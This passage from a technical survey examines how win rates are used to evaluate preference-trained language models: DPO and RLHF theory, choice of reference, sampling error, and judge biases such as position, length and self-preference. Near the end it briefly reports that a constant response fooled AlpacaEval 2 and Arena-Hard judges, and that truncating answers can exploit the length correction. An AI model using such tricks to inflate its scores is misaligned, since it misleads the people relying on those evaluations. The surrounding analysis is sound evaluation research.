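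Any evaluation is a mixture of simplest cases. Prevalence-consistency fixes the weight of each case and preference-consistency fixes its value, so an evaluation that meets both conditions must be a $\mathrm{WinRate}_h$, and every $\mathrm{WinRate}_h$ meets both. The share of dataset pairs that a policy's implicit reward ranks correctly does not meet both conditions, because it weights pairs by how often they occur in the dataset, even if the policy would almost never write either response.

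The theorem is sound, but its conditions are stronger than they look. Preference-consistency uses the same $h$ for every prompt, so a 90% preference counts equally whether the user wants a birthday poem or the right dose of a medicine. Prevalence-consistency makes the score a plain average, so it can't judge a policy by its worst 1% of responses. It also gives no credit for variety, since a policy that alternates between two equally good jokes must score the same as one that always tells the first. The theorem leaves open which $h$ and which reference to use.

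### Cycles and the choice of reference

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 90%. Suppose also that there are three policies, and each always writes a different one of these responses.

| Win rate | Reference writes A | Reference writes B | Reference writes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that always writes A | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Policy that always writes B | 10% | 50% | 90% |
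| Policy that always writes C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Each policy comes first against one reference and last against another, and all nine figures are correct. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when preferences are cyclic, there may be no response that beats all the others, so "optimal policy" has no clear meaning. One solution is to optimize the reference too, instead of keeping it fixed. Nash learning from human feedback seeks a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy produces each response a third of the time.

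DPO handles the same cycle badly. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a method that scores each response can represent preferences only if their log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of responses. Here each preference has log-odds of 2.2, so they add up to 6.6. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when A, B and C have equal implicit rewards. This returns the reference policy, so DPO learns nothing from the judge's preferences, even though they are strong and consistent. A larger model would not help, because it would still have to give each response a score.

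Full cycles seem to be uncommon when a good judge compares whole models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, they found cycles on 4% to 8% of prompts in the four sets of three models they examined most closely. Cycles were most frequent when the three models were similar in quality. After averaging over prompts and both orders of presentation, they found no cycles between models.

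The rankings still depended on the reference model. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference and ranked all of them by win rate. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every reference, and an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two references. This is a strict test, since two nearly equal models can swap places for trivial reasons. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to the judge's inconsistency. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 68% of the time.

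Averaging alone can produce such results from a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose there are two prompts and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D's lead over model E | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| Model E's lead over model F | 0 | 3 | 73% |
| Model D's lead over model F | 2 | 1 | 81% |

D and E tie when compared directly, but D does better against F. Part of E's large lead on the second prompt adds little to its win rate, because increasing a lead from 2 to 3 raises the chance of winning only slightly. The two offline methods in the experiment by Fisch and colleagues could differ in the same way.

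Some references are also more informative than others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the reference on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. They compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparisons between every pair of models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, agreement was highest (0.96) when the reference was the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B and lowest (0.82) when it was the strongest model, OpenAI's o3. Agreement with a ranking by human voters was much lower overall, but o3 was again the worst reference, at 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the best. Very weak references also did poorly. The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

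When o3 was the reference, every other model lost to it on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't help rank the other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a small difference between two models, a 55–45 split on the prompts where their results differ, would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the reference. Even with the most informative reference, it would take about 1,010, more than the benchmark contains.

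Many published win rates for offline methods are far from 50%, including Zephyr's on AlpacaEval and those of all eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared on Arena-Hard. Comparisons between win rates this extreme probably depend on a minority of the prompts.

### Narrow wins and bad losses

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. The log-odds version of win rate is therefore the policy's mean reward minus the reference's mean reward. This ranks policies by mean reward regardless of the reference, so mean reward meets Zhang and Ranganath's conditions for a legitimate evaluation as long as preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

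The ordinary win rate can rank policies differently. Suppose the reference responses all have a reward of 0.

| Policy | Reward of its responses | Win rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 on every prompt | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| Uneven | 1 on 90% of prompts, −3 on 10% | 66.3% | 0.6 |
| Reckless | 1 on 90% of prompts, −20 on 10% | 65.8% | −1.1 |

The reckless policy has a higher win rate than the steady one, although its mean reward is lower than the reference's. Reducing the reward of its failures from −3 to −20 lowers its win rate by only half a percentage point, because those responses already lose 95% of the time at −3.

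Win rate and mean reward always agree about two single responses to the same prompt. They agree about whole policies when one policy's rewards are at least as high as the other's throughout. They nearly agree when the rewards are close together, because the logistic function is almost straight near zero. For example, a reward lead of 0.5 gives a win rate of 62.2%, and a straight line would give 62.5%. Without a KL penalty, they also have the same optimum. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry every version of win rate, against every reference, is highest for a policy that writes only the responses with the highest reward.

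The KL penalty separates them again. The best policy for a regularised win rate is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim p_0}\big[h(P(y\succ y_0\mid x))\big]\Big)$$

If two responses have rewards 4 and 2 and $\beta=0.1$, maximising mean reward multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. Maximising the ordinary win rate against a reference response with reward 0 multiplies the odds by only 2.75, because both responses already beat the reference easily, with probabilities of 98% and 88%. The smaller change could be an advantage if the reward model's highest scores are unreliable. QRPO, the method based on quantiles, in effect maximises win rate rather than mean reward, because a response's quantile is its win rate against the reference policy when the reward model is the judge.

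No choice of $h$ helps if the preference probability doesn't reflect how serious a difference is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections that nearly every rater would prefer, one to an obvious spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. Both have a preference probability near 100%, so every $h$ gives them the same value. In another example, one model wins on two prompts out of three, each by a benefit of 0.2, but the other avoids a critical medical error worth 100 on the third. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only records of which response was better can always find the best available model, because benefits of different sizes can lead to exactly the same choices.

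One proposed remedy is to ask labellers how much better a response is, in money. Five labellers each said what they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. This took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better response. In one pair with a high price, the worse response to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In one with a low price, both responses explained "nuclear family" adequately. A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than DPO trained on the choices. This is not very surprising, since only the first model had seen any prices. The prices were also hypothetical, because the labellers did not have to pay them.

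Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard for models trained on prices. Arena-Hard scores are win rates, so these results can't show that the models avoided the rare, serious errors that motivated the work. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's, which covers only what preference data can justify, and a developer who cares about how serious errors are needs data other than preferences.

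### A divided population

When many people act as the judge, $P$ is an average over them. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If each user always picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, but A's average value is 0.36 and B's is 0.70.

Real choices are noisier than this, and people choose less consistently when they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model and picks A with probability $\sigma\big(c\,(u_A-u_B)\big)$, where $u$ is that person's value for a response and $c$ measures how consistently people choose. With $c=5$, the majority often picks B because it only slightly prefers A, while the minority strongly prefers B and almost never picks A. A's win rate is then 38%, so B wins, as it should. As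 individual choices become more consistent, the win rate reflects less of how strongly people feel, and A wins 53% of the time with $c=20$ and 60% with $c=50$.

Noisy comparisons don't always identify the best response. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which every win rate is 50% although one response is much more valuable than the rest. With $c=10$, for example, 9% of users could value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while 91% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. That response ties with each of the others, but its average value is about five times theirs.

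This implies a limit on every training method when each person judges only one pair. When $c$ is large and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee more than about $2/c$ of the best possible average value, however much data it has. Nash learning reaches this limit. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do only about half as well even without a constraint on KL divergence, and exponentially worse in $c$ with one.

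The larger losses arise because one set of rewards can't fit a population with divided preferences, so the fit depends on which pairs the raters compared. If raters compared A and B mostly with a popular response C, the rewards for A and B mainly reflect how they did against C. A policy that must stay close to a reference policy that rarely produces C then has to choose between A and B based on those results, when it should compare them with each other. These are worst cases, and the paper does not estimate how often real data approach them.

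### How far fine-tuning on preferred responses can go

The definition of win rate also makes it possible to calculate how much a training method could achieve at best. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response from each pair. Suppose both responses in every pair came from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and let $w(y)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats another response from that policy. A response can enter the chosen set from either position in a pair, so a policy that fits the chosen responses perfectly has

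$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)=2\,w(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Its win rate over the starting policy is the average of $w$ over its own responses, which equals the average of $2w^2$ over the starting policy's. Since $w$ averages one half, this gives Zhang and Ranganath's theorem:

$$\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})=0.5+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(w(y))\big]$$

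If two responses are equally likely and one is always better, the better one ties with itself half the time and wins the other half, so its $w$ is 0.75 and the worse one's is 0.25. The variance is 0.0625, and the win rate after fine-tuning is 0.625. Always writing the better response would give a win rate of 0.75, so fine-tuning achieves half of the possible gain. If all responses are equally good, the variance is zero and fine-tuning does not raise the win rate.

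If there are many different responses and the judge ranks them without error, $w$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is two thirds. No pattern of preferences gives a higher win rate. The fine-tuned policy's response is the winner of two draws from the starting policy, and the evaluation compares it with a third draw. If the three responses have a clear order, the third is the best one time in three, so the fine-tuned policy wins two thirds of the time. If they form a cycle, the third always beats the winner of the first two.

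Stricter selection raises the maximum win rate. In the same idealised case, training only on the top tenth of responses would give a win rate of 95%, but it would require scoring many responses and discarding most of them. The theorem doesn't apply to datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models and may be worse than the starting policy's own.

### Why a lower DPO loss can mean a lower win rate

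DPO has no such ceiling, because it has the same target as regularised reward maximisation. But until training reaches that target, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is DPO's coverage problem. Zhang and Ranganath note that it can arise even if the starting policy generated every response in the data, because the policy changes during training.

Fresh data would remove that problem but not the mismatch. Zhang and Ranganath show this with an idealized example. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the starting policy, and the loss uses the exact preference probabilities. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with raters preferring A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1.

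| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate over the starting policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Policy G | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Policy H | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

G has the lower loss, but H has the higher win rate and has moved slightly less far from the starting policy. H wins more often because it almost never writes C, the worst response. This also raises its loss, because its implicit rewards predict that raters prefer B to C 97% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. G's implicit rewards predict 14%, which gets the better response wrong but adds less to the loss than H's overconfidence. DPO's loss measures how well the policy predicts raters' choices, whereas win rate measures the quality of what the policy writes. Wills and colleagues prove that a loss close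 to its minimum guarantees accurate predictions of raters' choices, but they warn that accurate predictions do not establish better responses.

The difference between G and H is only 1.5 points, so the example proves that the mismatch exists but not that it is large in practice. It gives a reason to choose between saved versions of a DPO policy by win rate instead of loss. It may also help explain why stopping after one pass over the data often works well, long before the loss shows signs of overfitting.

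### Maximising win rate directly

An obvious response is to train on the win rate itself. RLHF already optimizes a log-odds version of it if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath tested such objectives with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Open Assistant data. They first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses. For each dataset, they then trained a judge model, relabelled every pair with it, and used the same judge to measure win rates over the starting policy on 100 test prompts. The judge agreed with the original labels only about 69% of the time, but this hardly matters here because they treated its labels as correct throughout.

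On the Open Assistant data, fine-tuning on preferred responses and DPO with a large $\beta$ achieved about the win rates that the theorem predicts. RLHF and DPO with a small $\beta$ fell well short of their predicted win rates.

They then used PPO to maximise three versions of win rate, with $h$ as the identity, the logarithm or the log-odds. They combined these with four values of $\beta$ and three sources of preference probabilities, including the judge itself. Across both datasets, this made 72 combinations, with win rates from 34% to 70%. In 19 of them, the trained policy lost to the starting policy more often than it won. No version of $h$ was consistently best, and exact preference probabilities didn't help. On Anthropic's dialogues, the log-odds objective gave win rates of 55% to 70% with a learned reward model but only 42% to 55% with the judge's own probabilities.

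Training loss predicted win rate much better than $\beta$, $h$ or the source of the probabilities did. Its rank correlation with win rate was highly significant ($p<0.0001$), while tests for the effects of the other three gave $p$-values between 0.13 and 0.97. Runs differed mainly in how well PPO had optimised the objective it was given.

Subtracting the reward of a reference response from RLHF's objective does not change which policy is best, but it makes the training signal noisier. On Anthropic's dialogues with $\beta=0.001$, the win rate was 70% without the subtraction and 52% with it. On the Open Assistant data with $\beta=0.1$, it was 67% without the subtraction and 73% with it. Two objectives with the same optimum therefore produced different win rates, and neither did better on both datasets.

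Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is best in theory, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning, but that the order reverses for ease of optimisation. They recommend running PPO with several random seeds. Their PPO runs used a small model and library defaults for everything except the batch size and a learning rate chosen from three values, so the shortfall is better evidence about that set-up than about what a well-tuned PPO system can reach.

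## How win rates are estimated and what distorts them

Win rate is an average over every possible prompt and response, so experimenters can only estimate it. They use a few hundred prompts, usually with one response to each. Zhang and Ranganath tested their policies on 100 prompts, so chance alone could move each of their win rates by up to ten percentage points. The judges that experimenters use also have biases.

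### From prompts to a percentage

The experimenter first chooses the prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as representative of what people asked Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trace them to five older test sets, including Anthropic's dialogue data. A policy trained on those dialogues has therefore already seen similar prompts.

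Arena-Hard is more demanding. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as how specific it was and how much expertise it required. After dropping low-scoring prompts and topics, they drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. Most of the 500 prompts are technical problems.

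The policy then answers each prompt, and its responses depend on the sampling settings. *RainbowPO* used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1. Top-p sampling limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. With a top-p of 0.1, the most probable token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 10%, so these responses were almost deterministic despite the temperature. If a paper reports only the temperature, readers can think the responses were more random than they were.

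The judge then receives the prompt, the policy's response and the reference response. AlpacaEval puts the two responses in random order. Arena-Hard runs the judge twice on each prompt, once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts for 500 prompts.

Win rates also depend on how the experimenter converts the judge's verdicts into numbers. AlpacaEval uses the probability the judge assigns to choosing the policy's response. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which tests a variant of DPO on Arena-Hard, counts a tie as half a win. The original Arena-Hard procedure has five levels of verdict, penalises a heavy loss more than a narrow one, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. An "Arena-Hard win rate" can therefore refer to slightly different quantities in different papers.

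*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package that runs several of these benchmarks, has the judge score both responses from 0 to 10 and converts the score difference $d$ into a preference probability $\sigma(0.3\,d)$. If the policy scored 8 and the reference 6 on every prompt, counting wins would give a win rate of 100%, while averaging these probabilities would give 65%.

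### Sampling error

If the policy wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the 95% interval around that share is about

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is 3.5 percentage points either way. It is 4.4 points with 500 prompts and about 6 with 256. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. These figures assume that every verdict is a win or a loss. Ties and fractional verdicts vary less, so the figures slightly overstate the error when a benchmark uses them.

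A common alternative is the bootstrap. The experimenter draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. After doing this about 1,000 times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They should resample prompts rather than individual verdicts, because two verdicts on the same pair of responses are not independent, and judging each pair in both orders therefore does not double the sample size.

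Neither interval accounts for the judge's systematic biases or the variation between training runs. If a second run with a different random seed would have scored four points lower, that difference could not be detected from the first run's 805 verdicts.

Most papers compare two policies, and the difference between their win rates has a wider interval than either win rate alone. If both win rates were near 50% and the results were independent, the interval would be 4.9 points either way on AlpacaEval. But both policies answer the same prompts and tend to do well on the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, analyzing the difference on each prompt narrows the interval to 3.5 points either way.

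Comparing the two policies' responses directly is often better still. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55–45 split this way takes 617 prompts when there are no ties, compared with more than 1,000 when each policy is compared with a third model. To compare a new training method with a similar existing one, they advise using the newly trained model as the reference. For a paper claiming that a new loss beats DPO, this would mean judging the DPO policy's responses against the new policy's.

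### Choosing the reference responses

Experiments on offline alignment use four main kinds of reference.

| Reference responses | What a win rate above 50% means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text, such as Reddit users' own summaries | The judge prefers the policy to those writers | The writers may have made little effort |
| The dataset's chosen responses | The judge prefers the policy to responses that raters picked | Some chosen responses are wrong |
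| The starting model's responses | The judge thinks training improved the model | Results from different starting models are not comparable |
| A strong model's responses | The judge prefers the policy to that model | Small policies lose most comparisons, and the reference goes out of date |

Win rate depends heavily on the choice of reference, and the same model can score 79% against one reference and 48% against another. The starting model is the natural reference for measuring whether training helped, since it scores 50% against itself by definition. Using a strong model's responses as the reference, as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard do, makes it easier to compare papers, provided they also use the same judge and settings.

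| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

In AlpacaEval 2, the same model writes the reference responses and judges other models' responses against them, so any bias toward its own writing lowers every other model's win rate.

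Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a reference close in ability to the models under test. They could check a reference with only ten prompts and at least three models by estimating how often it would distinguish between two models. These estimates had a correlation of over 0.86 with the figures from the full benchmark and reliably identified the worst references.

### Choosing the judge

Human judges are the obvious choice for measuring human preferences, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Rafailov and colleagues could collect only a few hundred human judgements per comparison to check GPT-4's ratings of DPO.

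A reward model treated as the truth scores each response separately and gives the same score every time, so it has no position bias and its preferences never form a cycle. This makes it useful for testing whether an algorithm optimises what it is supposed to. However, a high win rate under this judge shows that people prefer the responses only to the extent that the reward model matches human preferences. If a related reward model also supplied the training signal, the evaluation will miss the errors that the two models share.

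Language models are now the usual judges because they are cheap. In 2024, Li and colleagues put the cost of testing one model on Arena-Hard at $20. In 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues paid $0.25 for 1,000 verdicts from Gemma 4 31B, an open model that matched human votes as well as any other judge they tried.

The judges still matched human votes poorly. The team measured agreement on answers from 20 strong models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The general-purpose models they tested scored between 0.11 and 0.17, and a judge trained for the task scored 0.08. With evenly split wins and no ties, a kappa of 0.17 would mean agreeing on about 58% of comparisons. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the votes rather than the judges, because when the team judged 200 French and English prompts by hand, their own kappa was only 0.2.

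A win rate can still be useful when agreement on single comparisons is weak. Random disagreements pull every win rate towards 50%, but with enough prompts they don't change the order of the policies. Systematic disagreements are more serious because they can change the order.

### Position

Many judges favour a response because of where it appears. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the responses in 419 deliberately difficult pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of them. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still changed its verdict on 14.7%.

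Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 14.7% of prompts, and the policy wins 60% of the rest. The policy's win rate is 66% if its response always comes first and 51% if it always comes second. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives 58.5%. This average favours neither side, but it slightly understates the policy's lead on the prompts where order doesn't decide the verdict. Random ordering gives the same figure on average, with more noise.

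### Length

Judges also tend to prefer long answers, which matters here because preference training often makes answers longer. To test how easily length changes AlpacaEval win rates, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates before and after their correction for length.

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
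| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the reference's. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{policy wins on }x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell(y)-\ell(y_0)}{s}\right)+\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

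Here $\theta$ is the policy's general advantage over the reference, $\ell$ is the length of a response, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Tanh flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. $\gamma_x$ describes how hard prompt $x$ is for the reference model. Dubois and colleagues estimate it once from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the prompts.

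For example, suppose $\theta=-0.4$, $\phi=0.8$, the policy's response is one standard deviation longer than the reference's, and the prompt term is zero. The predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4+0.8\times0.76)$, or 55%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. A Mistral model trained with KTO had a raw win rate of 33.2%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 29.7% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this increase is not conclusive ($p=0.07$).

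The regression assumes that a given length difference shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt, and that none of this shift reflects quality. A longer answer to a request for a travel plan may be better because it contains more of the plan, and the correction removes that advantage too. The regression also needs the length difference to vary between prompts. If a policy's answers are all much longer than the reference's, the length term is nearly constant and can't be separated from $\theta$. A penalty on $\phi$ then leaves much of the length effect in the policy's score. Dubois and colleagues added this penalty because people could otherwise exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters. Doing this raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

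AlpacaEval 2's length correction is incomplete. It narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length. A lead of two or three points could easily come from length even after the correction, so papers should also report average answer lengths.

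Arena-Hard has a similar option called style control, which also corrects for headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same request lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8.

### Related models and constant outputs

A judge may favour its own writing or that of related models. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same AlpacaEval responses, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference. Each row of the table shows the win rates one judge gave four other models.

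| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large, acting as a judge, gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, much higher than the other judges gave it. But it also gave every other model a higher win rate than the other judges did, so self-preference explains only part of the difference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

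The models in this test differed widely in quality. A smaller bias could change which of two versions of DPO wins, particularly if one trained on labels from the judge's own model family, as when a model trained on UltraFeedback is scored by the original AlpacaEval 2 judge. Using a judge from another company is a simple check. Li and colleagues also combined verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena to 96.5%, from 93.2% and 95.2% for the two judges alone.

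Automatic judges can also fail completely. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same response to every prompt and obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Anyone who read a few of the responses would notice the problem immediately, which is a good reason to publish responses along with win rates.

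### Verdicts that change

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same two responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected over 10,000 judgements from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 29 questions, including 50 repeated comparisons per question and judge. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. About half the questions had almost no such differences, but on 28% of the questions more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority.

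Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Paraphrasing the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions.

These figures probably overstate the problem for most benchmarks. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses that were close in quality, and both judges come from OpenAI. The order of the responses also varied between repeats, so some flips may reflect position bias rather than chance.

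Yagubyan concludes that a benchmark of 100 questions will contain about 14 wrong outcomes, and recommends at least ten repeats. That makes sense for judging a single comparison, where the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time. In a win rate, however, flips in opposite directions partly cancel. If each verdict on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts had a 13.6% chance of flipping, the flips would add a standard error of about 1.2 points, which the ordinary confidence interval already includes. They would also pull the result towards 50%, so a policy with a true win rate of 70% would score about 65%. An experimenter who can afford more verdicts usually gains more from new prompts than from repeats.

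Changing the judge can also shift results. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges from two families on four datasets. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B raised accuracy on the difficult pairs from 46% to 62%, but successive MiniMax releases differed by at most about two points. No judge was best on every dataset. A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate, and researchers who switch judges need to score their baselines again.

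Asking one judge several times and taking a vote does not remove its systematic errors. With Qwen3 1.7B as the judge, a vote over five verdicts was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single verdict. Combining verdicts from different models helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found much the same with larger panels. The majority verdict of 17 judges differed from the human label on 34% of Chatbot Arena items, and even unanimous panels were sometimes wrong. They propose a risk score for each item that combines how divided the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others' verdicts predict, and how much the verdicts change when the order or instructions change. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, disagreement with the human labels fell to 19.5%, compared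 with 22% to 25% when simpler measures of uncertainty were used to select the items. Dropping the risky items would remove close contests and so change what the win rate measures. Sending those items to human judges avoids this.

### Intransitive verdicts

Cyclic preferences, which make a ranking depend on the reference, can be much more common with a weaker judge. Xu and colleagues found them on 21% to 23% of prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, and on at most 8% with GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles were about as common when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close, which suggests that its preferences often had little to do with quality.

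Averaging the results from both orders removed part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues instead used one random order per comparison, a few cycles appeared even between whole models. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that changing the instructions, using six prompt templates, brought only limited improvement.

The main proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Comparing 20 models this way takes 190 pairings, instead of 19 against a single baseline, so a second proposed version matches a new model with opponents of similar strength and needs only about five pairings to place it. With three policies there are only three pairings, so a paper can report them all.

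### Do the standard benchmarks still separate models?

In 2024, Li and colleagues checked how many pairs among 20 models had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. The models ranged from Vicuna 33B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of these pairs were easy to separate.

Lushtaku and colleagues repeated the exercise with open models in August 2026, using Gemma 4 31B as judge. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

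| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78% (75–80) | 81% (78–84) | 50% (46–53) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 54% (51–58) | 53% (48–57) | 15% (13–18) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 44% (41–47) | 51% (46–55) | 13% (10–15) |
| SmolLM3 3B | 28% (25–31) | 24% (20–28) | 4% (3–6) |
| Apertus 8B | 9% (7–11) | 13% (10–15) | 2% (1–3) |

AlpacaEval and the older Arena-Hard still separate most of these small models. But a model with nine billion parameters beats their GPT-4 references about four times out of five, so there is little room to distinguish much stronger models. Arena-Hard v2.0 has the opposite problem, since its references beat the weakest models almost every time. Of the three benchmarks, only AlpacaEval clearly separated the two Olmo models.

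Research on offline alignment has been slow to adopt newer benchmarks. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still report results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The first two are defensible choices because many of these experiments train older models with seven or eight billion parameters, whose win rates are mostly well below 50%. MT-Bench adds little. Arena-Hard v2.0 is a better choice for stronger models.

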